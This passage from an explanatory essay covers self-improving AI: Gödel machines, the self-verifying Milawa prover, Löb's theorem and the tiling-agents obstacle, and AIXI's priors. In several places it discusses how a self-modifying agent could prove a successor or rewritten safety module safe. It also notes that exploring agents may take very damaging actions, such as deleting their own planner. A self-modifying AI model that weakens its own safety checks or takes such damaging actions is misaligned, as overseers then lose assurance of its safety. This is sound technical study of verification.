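The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. If there are $K$ instructions to choose from, a technique $w$ of $l$ instructions gets a share of $P(w) = K^{-l}$. The search runs in phases, and in phase $i$ each technique may run for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. Short techniques therefore run early, and every technique eventually gets as much time as it needs. With ten instructions, for example, a technique three instructions long has a share of 1/1,000, which gives it one step in phase 10 and about 1,000 steps in phase 20.

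Suppose some technique $w$ can prove a theorem of difficulty $k$ in $f(k)$ steps. Even if $w$ isn't identified in advance, the searcher needs only about $f(k)/P(w)$ steps in total. The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't depend on the theorem's difficulty, so the total is written as $O(f(k))$, a notation that describes how fast the number of steps grows and ignores constant factors. In this sense the searcher is asymptotically optimal.

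The guarantee ignores a constant factor that can be enormous. If the right technique is 30 instructions long, with ten possible choices for each instruction, and needs 1,000 steps, the searcher needs about 10³⁰ × 1,000 = 10³³ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 32 million years, or about 63 million years for a harder theorem that needs 2,000 steps. The guarantee holds in both cases, because doubling the work of the best technique only doubles the total.

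Schmidhuber himself makes this complaint about earlier universal search methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter, which he says have constant slowdowns typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argues that a Gödel machine can escape these slowdowns because it can rewrite its own searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite without any speedup.

Later proofs could take much less computation to find. In an optional extension, the searcher keeps each successful technique and spends half its time on new techniques that begin with the most recent successful one. If the next proof needs the same 30 instructions plus five more, this half of the search only has to find the five, trying about 10⁵ combinations instead of 10³⁵. DreamCoder's routines save computation in the same way. Programmers can also help by adding useful theorems as initial axioms, and Schmidhuber ends by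 asking which ones they should add. Today they could also use a language model to suggest proofs, since the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher. These methods only help if a proof of the rewrite's benefit exists.

### A faster subroutine and a new set of weights

A hypothetical Gödel machine earns one point for every list it sorts, with an endless supply of lists and 10¹² steps left for sorting. Each list takes 1,000 steps, including 400 for a subroutine that compares numbers. The searcher finds a version of the subroutine that takes only 200 steps, and installing it would take a million steps. The machine would sort a billion lists with the old subroutine and about 1.25 billion with the new one.

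A proof of this benefit looks feasible. The machine has to show that both subroutines always give the same answers, and count their steps using the hardware axioms. It also has to consider what the searcher might find later, but the rewrite doesn't change the searcher, so the main loss is a short delay. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. He notes that the machine need not calculate the exact utility of either option, only prove which is higher.

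Even a speed-up can be hard to justify, depending on the task. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, and receives a reward of $1/t$ if it succeeds at time $t$. A faster solver increases the reward only if the machine settles the conjecture within its lifetime; otherwise the reward is zero with either solver. Because the target theorem requires a strict improvement, the machine would first have to prove that it will succeed, which could be about as hard as the original problem. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which permits any change that provably does no harm. The machine then only has to show that the new solver would finish no later than the old one, including the time the switch takes.

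Suppose the solver is a neural network that labels photographs, earning a point for each correct label, and a round of training produces candidate new weights. The design allows this in principle; Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, lists a recurrent neural network as possible hardware. The machine can prove what the old or new weights will output for a given photograph, since that is a long calculation. But the future photographs and their correct labels are unknown. The machine can't avoid this problem by proving that the new weights are at least as good on every photograph, because they will almost certainly mislabel some that the old ones labelled correctly.

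The programmers could add axioms stating that future photographs will come from the same source as past ones, each independent of the others, and that every level of accuracy is equally likely before any test. The machine then tests both sets of weights on 1,000 fresh photographs, and the old weights get 900 right while the new ones get 930. Under these assumptions, the expected accuracy on the next photograph is (900 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 89.9%, for the old weights and 92.9% for the new. The machine can therefore prove an expected benefit, but only by using an assumption that an engineer relying on the same test would also make. If next year's photographs are different, the proof will still be valid but the prediction may be wrong.

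The target theorem must show a benefit over the rest of the machine's lifetime, not just an immediate improvement. If a neural network keeps training, today's weights affect every later round, and a change that helps it label photographs better now might make it learn more slowly afterwards. No general theorem rules this out, so a machine that required proof would reject almost every step of ordinary training, including the steps that work. It could still accept a few special changes, such as deleting a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, which saves time without affecting the output.

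Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built self-modifying learners that relied on measurement. Their success-story algorithm periodically undid changes that had not raised the rate of reward. Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. He regards the Gödel machine as theoretically much more powerful, because measured success does not show that a change was the best choice. For network weights, though, measured success is usually the only evidence available. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, also tests its changes instead of proving their benefit.

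### Schmidhuber's replies to objections

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore be impossible to prove useful, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore them. He also accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine could never prove any target theorem. He replies that without a proof, "humans cannot do much either".

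This is a good reply to someone who also insists on proof, but engineers often improve systems based on tests. In the photograph example, they would adopt the new weights and probably be right. The main obstacle to a proof in that example is missing information about future photographs, not incompleteness, and a more powerful logic would not supply that information.

A related objection comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. A simpler answer is that the searcher only has to find some rewrites it can prove beneficial, without judging every possible rewrite. The sorting example suggests that such rewrites exist.

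Critics told Schmidhuber that AI systems couldn't prove non-trivial theorems without human help at crucial points. He replied that computers were playing a growing role in important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, and that people find hard proofs hard too. The objection looks much weaker now that AI systems have proved Olympiad problems in Lean. But those problems come with precise statements and settled axioms. For a machine in the real world, somebody has to write axioms about the environment that are both true and strong enough to be useful, and better proof search does not provide them.

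Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now, without first working out the best route. To handle uncertainty, he would add the standard axioms of probability and let theorems about unreliable hardware hold only with a certain probability. The problem can then be stated formally, but the machine still needs reasonable initial probabilities.

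### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, led work on implementing the Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully implemented it. They found three problems with the original specification. Its sum over future time steps was hard to program, its target theorem did not explicitly mention `switchprog`, and the specification did not make clear how the memory should represent the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifetime.

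Their solution uses continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation is an explicit record of what a program is going to do next. For example, it might contain "run A; then, if B is true, run C, otherwise run D". The new target theorem compares two of them:

$$u_{\bar s}\big(s,\{\text{wait until } t;\ \text{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar s}\big(s,\{\text{scheduler}\}\big)$$

The scheduler is the program that alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side again means carrying on as before. The state being evaluated is $s$, and $\bar s$ is the state that holds the utility function used to evaluate it. Keeping them separate ensures that the rewrite is evaluated with the old utility function, even if the rewrite would install a new one.

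The searcher could derive theorems from the axioms until it reached one of this form. Or it could propose a specific change, such as a standard compiler optimisation, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine until it settled the comparison or ran out of time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber say that adding such a searcher to an existing program is "always harmless". If the searcher takes 50% of the processing time, they suggest using a computer that is twice as fast. But the original program would also run twice as fast on that computer without the searcher, so the searcher still slows it down until it finds an improvement.

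Much of the practical work went into letting a program inspect and change itself while running. Their chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) develops the theory behind a language and interpreter for this purpose. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described a working system called Sleight. A Sleight program could read and modify its own code, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls, with about 50 million opportunities a second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. It could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine underneath.

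Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still writing a Sleight program that encoded the rules by which Sleight runs programs. The machine needs this description before it can prove anything about its own behaviour. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that had limited resources and included the prover itself. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a rewrite that a machine had proved beneficial and then adopted. Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results. He was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small starting program, and thought that people might have to teach, test and correct such systems as they developed.

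## Milawa and Löb's theorem: when a prover can approve its replacement

A Gödel machine has to prove things about what its own prover will accept in future, and Steunebrink thought Löb's theorem might prevent this. Yet a program called Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times, each time after proving that the replacement was acceptable. Jared Davis built it as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. Milawa succeeds because it has to prove less about its replacement than a self-modifying agent seems to need.

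### Eleven levels of proof checker

A checker that people can easily inspect accepts only tiny steps, so its proofs are enormous. A prover that takes large steps is a complicated program, and complicated programs have bugs. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) lists 17 releases in which developers fixed reasoning errors in ACL2, an established prover that Milawa imitates.

Milawa starts with a simple checker, Level 1, that accepts only the basic rules of its logic. One rule lets a proof state "not A, or A" for any formula A. Another, called cut, takes "A or B" and "not A, or C" and concludes "B or C". Suppose that a proof has reached "A or B" and needs "B or A". At Level 1 this takes two more lines:

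```text
1.  A or B         (already proved)
2.  not A, or A    (basic rule)
3.  B or A         (cut, from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)
```

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step. It has 26 new rules of this kind, including one for moving brackets that replaces eight Level 1 steps. Later levels add rules for equality, for splitting a goal into cases, and for rewriting, which simplifies a formula using theorems already proved. Level 11, the last checker, is really a theorem prover, because a single step can run a series of tactics.

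A command called `switch` installs a new checker. The kernel obeys it only if the current checker has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, which Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give in roughly this form:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{new}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists p:\ \mathrm{level1}(p)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{conclusion}(p)=\mathrm{conclusion}(x)$$

In other words, whenever the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof of some formula, there is a Level 1 proof $p$ of the same formula.

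To prove this for a new rule, Davis wrote a function that fills in the missing Level 1 steps. For the swap, the function takes a proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proved that the function always produces a valid proof with the right conclusion, so it never has to run when someone uses the rule. *Milawa*, a summary of Davis's work by his supervisor, Moore, explains that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because Davis proved that it exists.

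The fidelity claim doesn't require the new checker to be better than the old one. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install, though useless. A Gödel machine's target theorem would rule out such a change, because it requires the change to be beneficial. In Milawa, Davis decided which rules were worth adding after measuring which kinds of step took up the most space in proofs.

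Davis needed the intermediate levels because a Level 1 proof of the whole prover's fidelity was far too large for his computers. The Level 1 proof for Level 2 alone fills 1.7 GB. Level 2 allowed shorter proofs, which made it feasible to verify Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. This is recursive in the sense defined earlier, since each accepted change helped with the next, but the ideas for the changes came from Davis, not from Milawa.

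Davis used the full prover to find these proofs before he had reason to trust it. He compares using a prover to verify itself to asking a person, "Do you ever lie?" So he had software translate the proof about each level into a form that the level below could check. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11.

### What the levels gained

Davis built the same proofs at different levels to compare them, and the table shows two examples. Lemma A is about a rule for chaining "if and only if" statements, and lemma B is about the routine that calculates values, such as 120 for the factorial of 5. Sizes are in millions of conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data, and proof-checking times are in seconds.

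| Level | Size of A | Time for A | Size of B | Time for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 | out of memory | – |
| 2 | 441 | 2,968 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 234 | 914 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | 36 | 332 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | 76 | 50 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 27 | 163 |

Checking lemma B took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11. The gains depend on the proof. For example, moving from Level 7 to Level 8 makes lemma A's proof larger but much faster to check.

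Proof search improved much less. The search for lemma B took 354 seconds at Level 2 and 346 at Level 11, and the search for lemma A fell from about 39 seconds to 12. This makes sense because Davis used essentially the same search tactics throughout, and the levels mainly changed how much detail the finished proof had to contain. The higher levels also didn't make any new theorems provable in principle, because the fidelity claim implies that everything Level 11 accepts has a Level 1 proof, even if that proof is too large for any computer to store.

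The complete set of proofs contains 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 GB. Davis checked it on several computers with different versions of Lisp, with runs taking between 19 hours and 13 days. Some of the Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. The main programming and proving took him about two and a half years.

### From Level 1 down to machine code

Trusting Level 1 still means trusting its logic, its source code and the Lisp system that runs it. Davis had originally asked readers to check the logic and the code. He and Magnus Myreen later verified all three in the proof assistant HOL4. They proved that every theorem of Milawa's logic is true, and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp follow this logic. They also built a new Lisp system, Jitawa, and verified its 8,200 machine instructions. These results show that Milawa running on Jitawa can never report a false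 statement as proved, no matter how anyone uses the `switch` command.

The Lisp system is especially important for a program that replaces its own checker. The fidelity claim describes the new checker as a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a compiled program. If the compiler made a mistake, the kernel could run a checker that nobody had verified. Davis and Myreen also ruled out the possibility of a new checker printing a false message that it has proved a theorem, because functions in Milawa's logic have no access to the print command.

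The result still depends on HOL4, the accuracy of a mathematical model of the processor, a small unverified start-up program, and the hardware. Jitawa also takes five days to run through all the levels, about eight times as long as a fast conventional Lisp.

HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because its own logic is stronger. Löb's theorem shows why Milawa couldn't do the same for itself.

### Löb's theorem

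Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". This is itself a statement that $T$ can express, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. The natural way to say that $T$ is trustworthy about $\varphi$ is $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, or "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

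$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi,\ \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove that it is trustworthy about $\varphi$ only if it can prove $\varphi$ anyway.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Roughly, $L$ says "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Gödel's method for constructing such sentences gives

$$T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi).$$

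The proof also relies on three standard properties of provability. First, if $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, the statement that $\psi$ is provable in $T$. Second, $T$ proves the first property in formal form, $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$. Third, $T$ proves $\Box(\psi \to \chi) \to (\Box\psi \to \Box\chi)$, meaning that if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion.

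Now assume that $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. The argument goes as follows:

1. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to \varphi)$, because $L$ implies $\Box L \to \varphi$, and $T$ can combine a proof of this implication with a proof of $L$.
2. $T \vdash \Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$, by combining theorems again.
3. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box\varphi$, because $\Box L$ already implies $\Box\Box L$.
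4. $T \vdash \Box L \to \varphi$, by the assumption.
5. $T \vdash L$, because line 4 is equivalent to $L$.
6. $T \vdash \Box L$, because $T$ proves that it proves line 5.
7. $T \vdash \varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

For example, let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". Then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false. If $T$ could prove this, it could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

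### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this theorem to agents that build other agents. The paper grew partly out of workshops run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent approves a similar agent, which approves another, and so on.

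Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 1,000 changes is about 63%. The steps of a proof don't add risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, every conclusion that follows from them is true, however long the chain. He thought proofs might be practical for changes to an AI's own code, because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment.

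Suppose an agent controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank must not overflow. The agent takes an action $b$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ of $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, and if it can't find a safe action, it closes the valve permanently. It could now hand over to a faster agent that follows exactly the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the new agent will do, since that would defeat the purpose of building something faster. So it needs a general argument:

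1. The new agent will do $b$ only if $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$.
2. If $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, then $b$ is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the new agent does will be safe.

The old agent can establish line 1 by examining the new agent's code. Line 2 is $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \to \mathrm{Safe}(b)$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for a particular action only if it can prove that action safe. If $T$ proved line 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including leaving the valve open. If $T$ proved $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

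This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is odd because the new agent uses the same rule as the old one. The designers presumably believed line 2 when they decided that the old agent was safe, but the old agent can't use their argument.

### Why Milawa avoids the obstacle

Milawa's fidelity claim and the agent's line 2 look similar but go in different directions:

$$\text{Milawa:}\quad \mathrm{New}(\varphi) \to \Box\varphi \qquad\qquad \text{Agent:}\quad \Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

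Here $\mathrm{New}(\varphi)$ means that the new checker accepts some proof of $\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ means that Level 1 could prove it. Milawa only has to prove that if the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, Level 1 could also prove that formula. This is trivial if the new checker is an exact copy of Level 1. Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof, because Milawa never has to prove that Level 1's theorems are true.

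Somebody still has to trust that Milawa's original logic is sound, because consistency is not enough. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". But the new theory proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and therefore that every statement has a proof. If Milawa used such a theory, it could prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts everything. The HOL4 proof provides evidence from outside Milawa that its original logic is sound.

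The tank agent could copy Milawa's approach by requiring a proof that its successor will only take actions that $T$ proves safe, without requiring a proof that these actions really are safe. Line 1 already meets this requirement, so the agent could approve its successor, and the successor could approve another.

The drawback is that the agent would judge its successor by whether it follows a rule, not by whether the tank overflows. The designers have to supply the belief that following the rule prevents overflows. The agent also can't use the rule to choose between two successors that both follow it, even if one would do far more good. A Gödel machine's target theorem compares the results of making a rewrite with those of not making it, so a proof that the successor follows a rule isn't enough.

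### Other ways round, and what they cost

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be a theory, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true. Let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve one that uses $T_{99}$, because $T_{100}$ proves that the theorems of $T_{99}$ are true. The verification of Milawa in HOL4 is a single step of this kind, from HOL4's stronger logic to Milawa's weaker one.

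After 100 replacements, the agent is using $T_0$ and can't approve another. The designers can start with a larger number, but they have to choose it in advance, and an agent that makes many small changes will reach $T_0$ quickly. Each successor also uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, even if it is much better at finding proofs.

Parametric polymorphism avoids fixing the number in advance. It uses a theory $T_\kappa$ that contains an unspecified whole number $\kappa$ and, for each statement $\varphi$, this axiom:

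$$\kappa > 0 \ \to\ \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

So if $T_\kappa$ proves something about $\kappa$, we can conclude that it holds for the next smaller number. The axiom is true whatever $\kappa$ is. If $\kappa$ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. If $\kappa$ is 1, it means that the theorems of $T_\kappa$ hold when $\kappa$ is 0, which they do because the theory is true in that case, as we have just seen. The same reasoning covers 2, 3 and every larger number.

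Now let the tank agent's goal be "no overflow for the next $\kappa$ steps", and let its successor act only on a proof of the same goal, starting one step later. If $\kappa$ is 0, the goal holds automatically. Otherwise, the successor's proof guarantees no overflow for $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover. The old agent can check the current step itself, which makes $\kappa$ steps in total. It can therefore prove its goal and approve the successor, which can then do the same. Because $\kappa$ can have any value, we can conclude from outside that the tank will never overflow.

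The agent can't draw this conclusion itself. $T_\kappa$ doesn't even prove that $\kappa$ is greater than 0, because the theory is also true when $\kappa$ is 0. The method works neatly for goals such as "no overflow so far", which we can divide into finite stretches of time. It is less clear how to use it for a goal such as "the tank will eventually be full", where losing a step each time may change the agent's goal.

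In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a principle of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in HOL4. They assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL, a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's theorems are true. They then showed how to ensure that $\varphi$ means the same inside the model as outside it, so that if HOL proves $\varphi$, $\varphi$ is true.

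This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the theory that proves the principle includes the extra assumption, while the theory being trusted does not. The result implements one form of self-trust, previously described on paper, in a working proof assistant, but someone has to accept an axiom that HOL can't justify. Fallenstein and Kumar also showed how to support repeated self-replacement with a technique related to parametric polymorphism, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

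Another option is to weaken the theory. The logician Dan Willard designed systems of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency. To make this possible, he gave up the ability to prove some basic facts, such as that any two numbers have a product. This would make ordinary software awkward to verify. The agent also needs more than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove that an unsafe action is safe.

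An agent could also stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Logical induction, which the next section covers, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Using probabilities may bring back the risk of error at each step, which Yudkowsky wanted proofs to avoid.

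### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and verification, argued in 2013 that it probably doesn't. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason for AI systems to be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs despite Rice's theorem, because they can write those programs to be easy to analyse.

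Steinhardt suggested that an AI could do the same with its successors. It could group the possible states of the world into finitely many categories and, for each category, list every category the new program might move to next. A computer can check a finite diagram like this completely. Some safe programs would fail the check because the categories are too crude, but the AI could choose a program that passes. He wanted MIRI to give a concrete example in which this kind of method fails because of the Löbian obstacle.

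Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem with MIRI, replied that even if people can trust their own reasoning, nobody has a formal account of how this works. We would like an agent to conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate, and no existing framework captures this. (Steinhardt later clarified that he hadn't meant to dismiss the problem just because people can solve it. His point was that human reasoning seems so far from running into Löb's theorem that the theorem is a strange place to start.)

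Another researcher working on the obstacle argued that Steinhardt had mistaken it for a problem about undecidability. MIRI already assumed an agent that requires a proof for each change. The difficulty arises when the first system tries to approve a successor that will build others. Nobody can analyse the millionth system in such a chain in detail, because earlier systems will have used design ideas that nobody has thought of yet. The first system needs a general reason to expect that safe systems will build safe systems, and the one that comes to mind is line 2.

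Another participant in the discussion described an AI that bakes cakes in a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The AI can also rewrite its own code, including the safety module, if the module approves. Would the module veto a change that replaced bubble sort, a slow sorting program, with merge sort, a faster one?

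Löb's theorem shouldn't stop an AI from replacing a program with one that always gives the same output, because the AI only has to prove that the outputs match, and that proof doesn't require the safety module to trust its own logic. A great many useful changes are of this type, which supports Steinhardt. Milawa's approach can also handle a new safety module that follows the same rule but runs faster, as long as it is enough to prove that the new module approves nothing the old one couldn't have approved. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle if the AI has to prove that everything the new module approves will keep the puppy alive.

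Steinhardt's objection has held up well as a description of how people build self-improving systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, avoids the obstacle by testing its changes. But tests don't give the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted over a long chain of changes. He accepted that his paper was far from realistic AI, and compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is a long way from building a good chess program. He thought someone who can't solve even the idealised problem is probably confused about the real one. He may be right, but people often build things that work before they have a complete theory of them.

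### Fixing the deduction system once

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala returned to the problem in 2026 while discussing his proposal for self-improvement with verified compilers, which a later section covers. He suggests choosing one formal deduction system at the start and keeping it throughout, so that nobody would ever have to introduce a new one or prove it consistent. The system would define formulas, proofs and a method for checking proofs. Every new program would come with a proof in this system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists.

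Milawa takes the second option, proving that a proof exists. The checking software can therefore improve while the deduction system stays fixed. A later program could use a checker like Level 11, which takes much larger steps, provided the checker comes with a proof of its fidelity to the original system.

The proposal allows many other changes. An AI could install a new compiler after proving that the compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. It could invent a new domain-specific language if it defined the language's meaning within the fixed system. It could also retrain a neural network that suggests proofs, without proving anything about the network, because the checker would reject any invalid suggestions.

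It rules out changing the standard of proof itself. Suppose the designers had chosen ordinary arithmetic. According to Goodstein's theorem, a certain process for generating whole numbers always reaches zero. This can be proved in set theory but not in ordinary arithmetic, so no sequence of approved improvements would let the AI prove it. The AI could prove that the theorem follows from the axioms of set theory, but it couldn't then treat the theorem as established. This may rarely matter for verifying software, since designers can start with a much stronger system, such as Lean's. If that system turned out to be inconsistent, though, every guarantee built on it would be worthless, and people would have to replace it.

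A fixed deduction system also doesn't specify what to prove, so `emptySort` would still pass an incomplete specification. Improvements without a suitable proof, such as most new neural network weights, would fail a strict requirement for proof of benefit. An AI could still adopt them in parts of the system where mistakes are acceptable or something else checks the output.

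## Optimal decision theory as a design target

Fixing the deduction system does not settle what an AI system should have to prove about its successor. The requirement is obvious for a sorting program, but a general-purpose agent will meet situations that its designers never thought of. One possible requirement is that the successor choose optimally in all of them. Decision theory gives this requirement a precise meaning, but no computer can meet the strongest version of it, and decision theorists disagree about which choice is optimal even in Newcomb's problem, a simple game with two boxes.

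To compare designs, we can apply the expected-utility rule to whole policies instead of single actions. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Its expected utility is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_\nu P(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\nu$ runs over the environments the agent might be in, $P(\nu)$ is the probability of each, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two possible environments, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A policy with an expected reward of 0.9 in the likelier one and 0.2 in the other has an expected utility of 0.69, so it beats a policy with an expected reward of 0.6 in both. The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from.

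### AIXI, the optimal agent that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, supplies the probabilities for an agent that starts with no information about its surroundings. It assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. An environment $\nu$ whose shortest program is $K(\nu)$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected utility under these weights. As it acts, its observations rule out some environments, and the rest gain relative weight.

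AIXI is uncomputable because calculating the weights requires knowing what every program eventually outputs, and some programs run for ever without producing anything. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and output a reward only if it finds one. There is no general method for determining whether such a program will ever finish. A computer can improve its estimates by running the programs for longer, but it can't calculate how large the remaining error is. When two actions look almost equally good, it may never determine which one AIXI would take.

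That alone wouldn't make AIXI useless as a target, since engineers often approximate things they can't compute. A more serious problem is that there are many versions of AIXI, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language and the theory gives no basis for choosing one. The choice hardly matters for prediction. A predictor sees the right answer after each guess, whatever it guessed, so changing the language alters its total number of mistakes by at most a constant. The choice can matter more for an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it takes.

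In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use this difference to construct a "dogmatic prior". The prior can be built around any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". For this policy, an environment called Hell behaves normally until the agent first presses right, after which its reward is zero for ever. In a suitably chosen language, Hell has a very short program, so it starts with ten times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together.

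The agent therefore gives Hell a probability of 10/11. If it presses right, its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the right button would give the maximum reward for ever. If pressing left gives 0.11, the agent should press left. It then sees exactly what it would have seen in an ordinary environment, so the probability of Hell stays at 10/11 and it presses left again. An agent with this prior will never try the right button as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the left one.

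The prior meets every formal condition in AIXI's definition, because it gives every environment some weight. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into an ordinary one may not exclude it. In this example, an ordinary program needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic language, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose the ordinary language used for comparison, which again raises the question of which language to choose.

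AIXI's other claims to optimality don't help much. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing, because for any policy some environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes every departure. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a proposed measure of intelligence, but the measure uses the same kind of weights, so a different choice of language can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum.

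A computable agent can have a similar problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from taking any action.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent would eventually press the right button, but some buttons really are dangerous. BayesExp, an agent that provably learns to do well on average in the long run, has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging. It can also satisfy its guarantee by falling into a trap where every policy earns equally little, since whatever it does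 there is optimal. For a system that can rewrite itself, deleting its own planner would be a dangerous exploratory action of this kind.

### The best program for a given machine

An alternative is to put the computer into the definition. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed that designers should look for the best program a particular machine can run, instead of the best action in each situation. In symbols,

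$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. They call this bounded optimality. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but needs 10⁵⁰ times too long is useless in a tournament, because it loses on time. A bounded-optimal program plays as well as its computer allows before the clock runs out.

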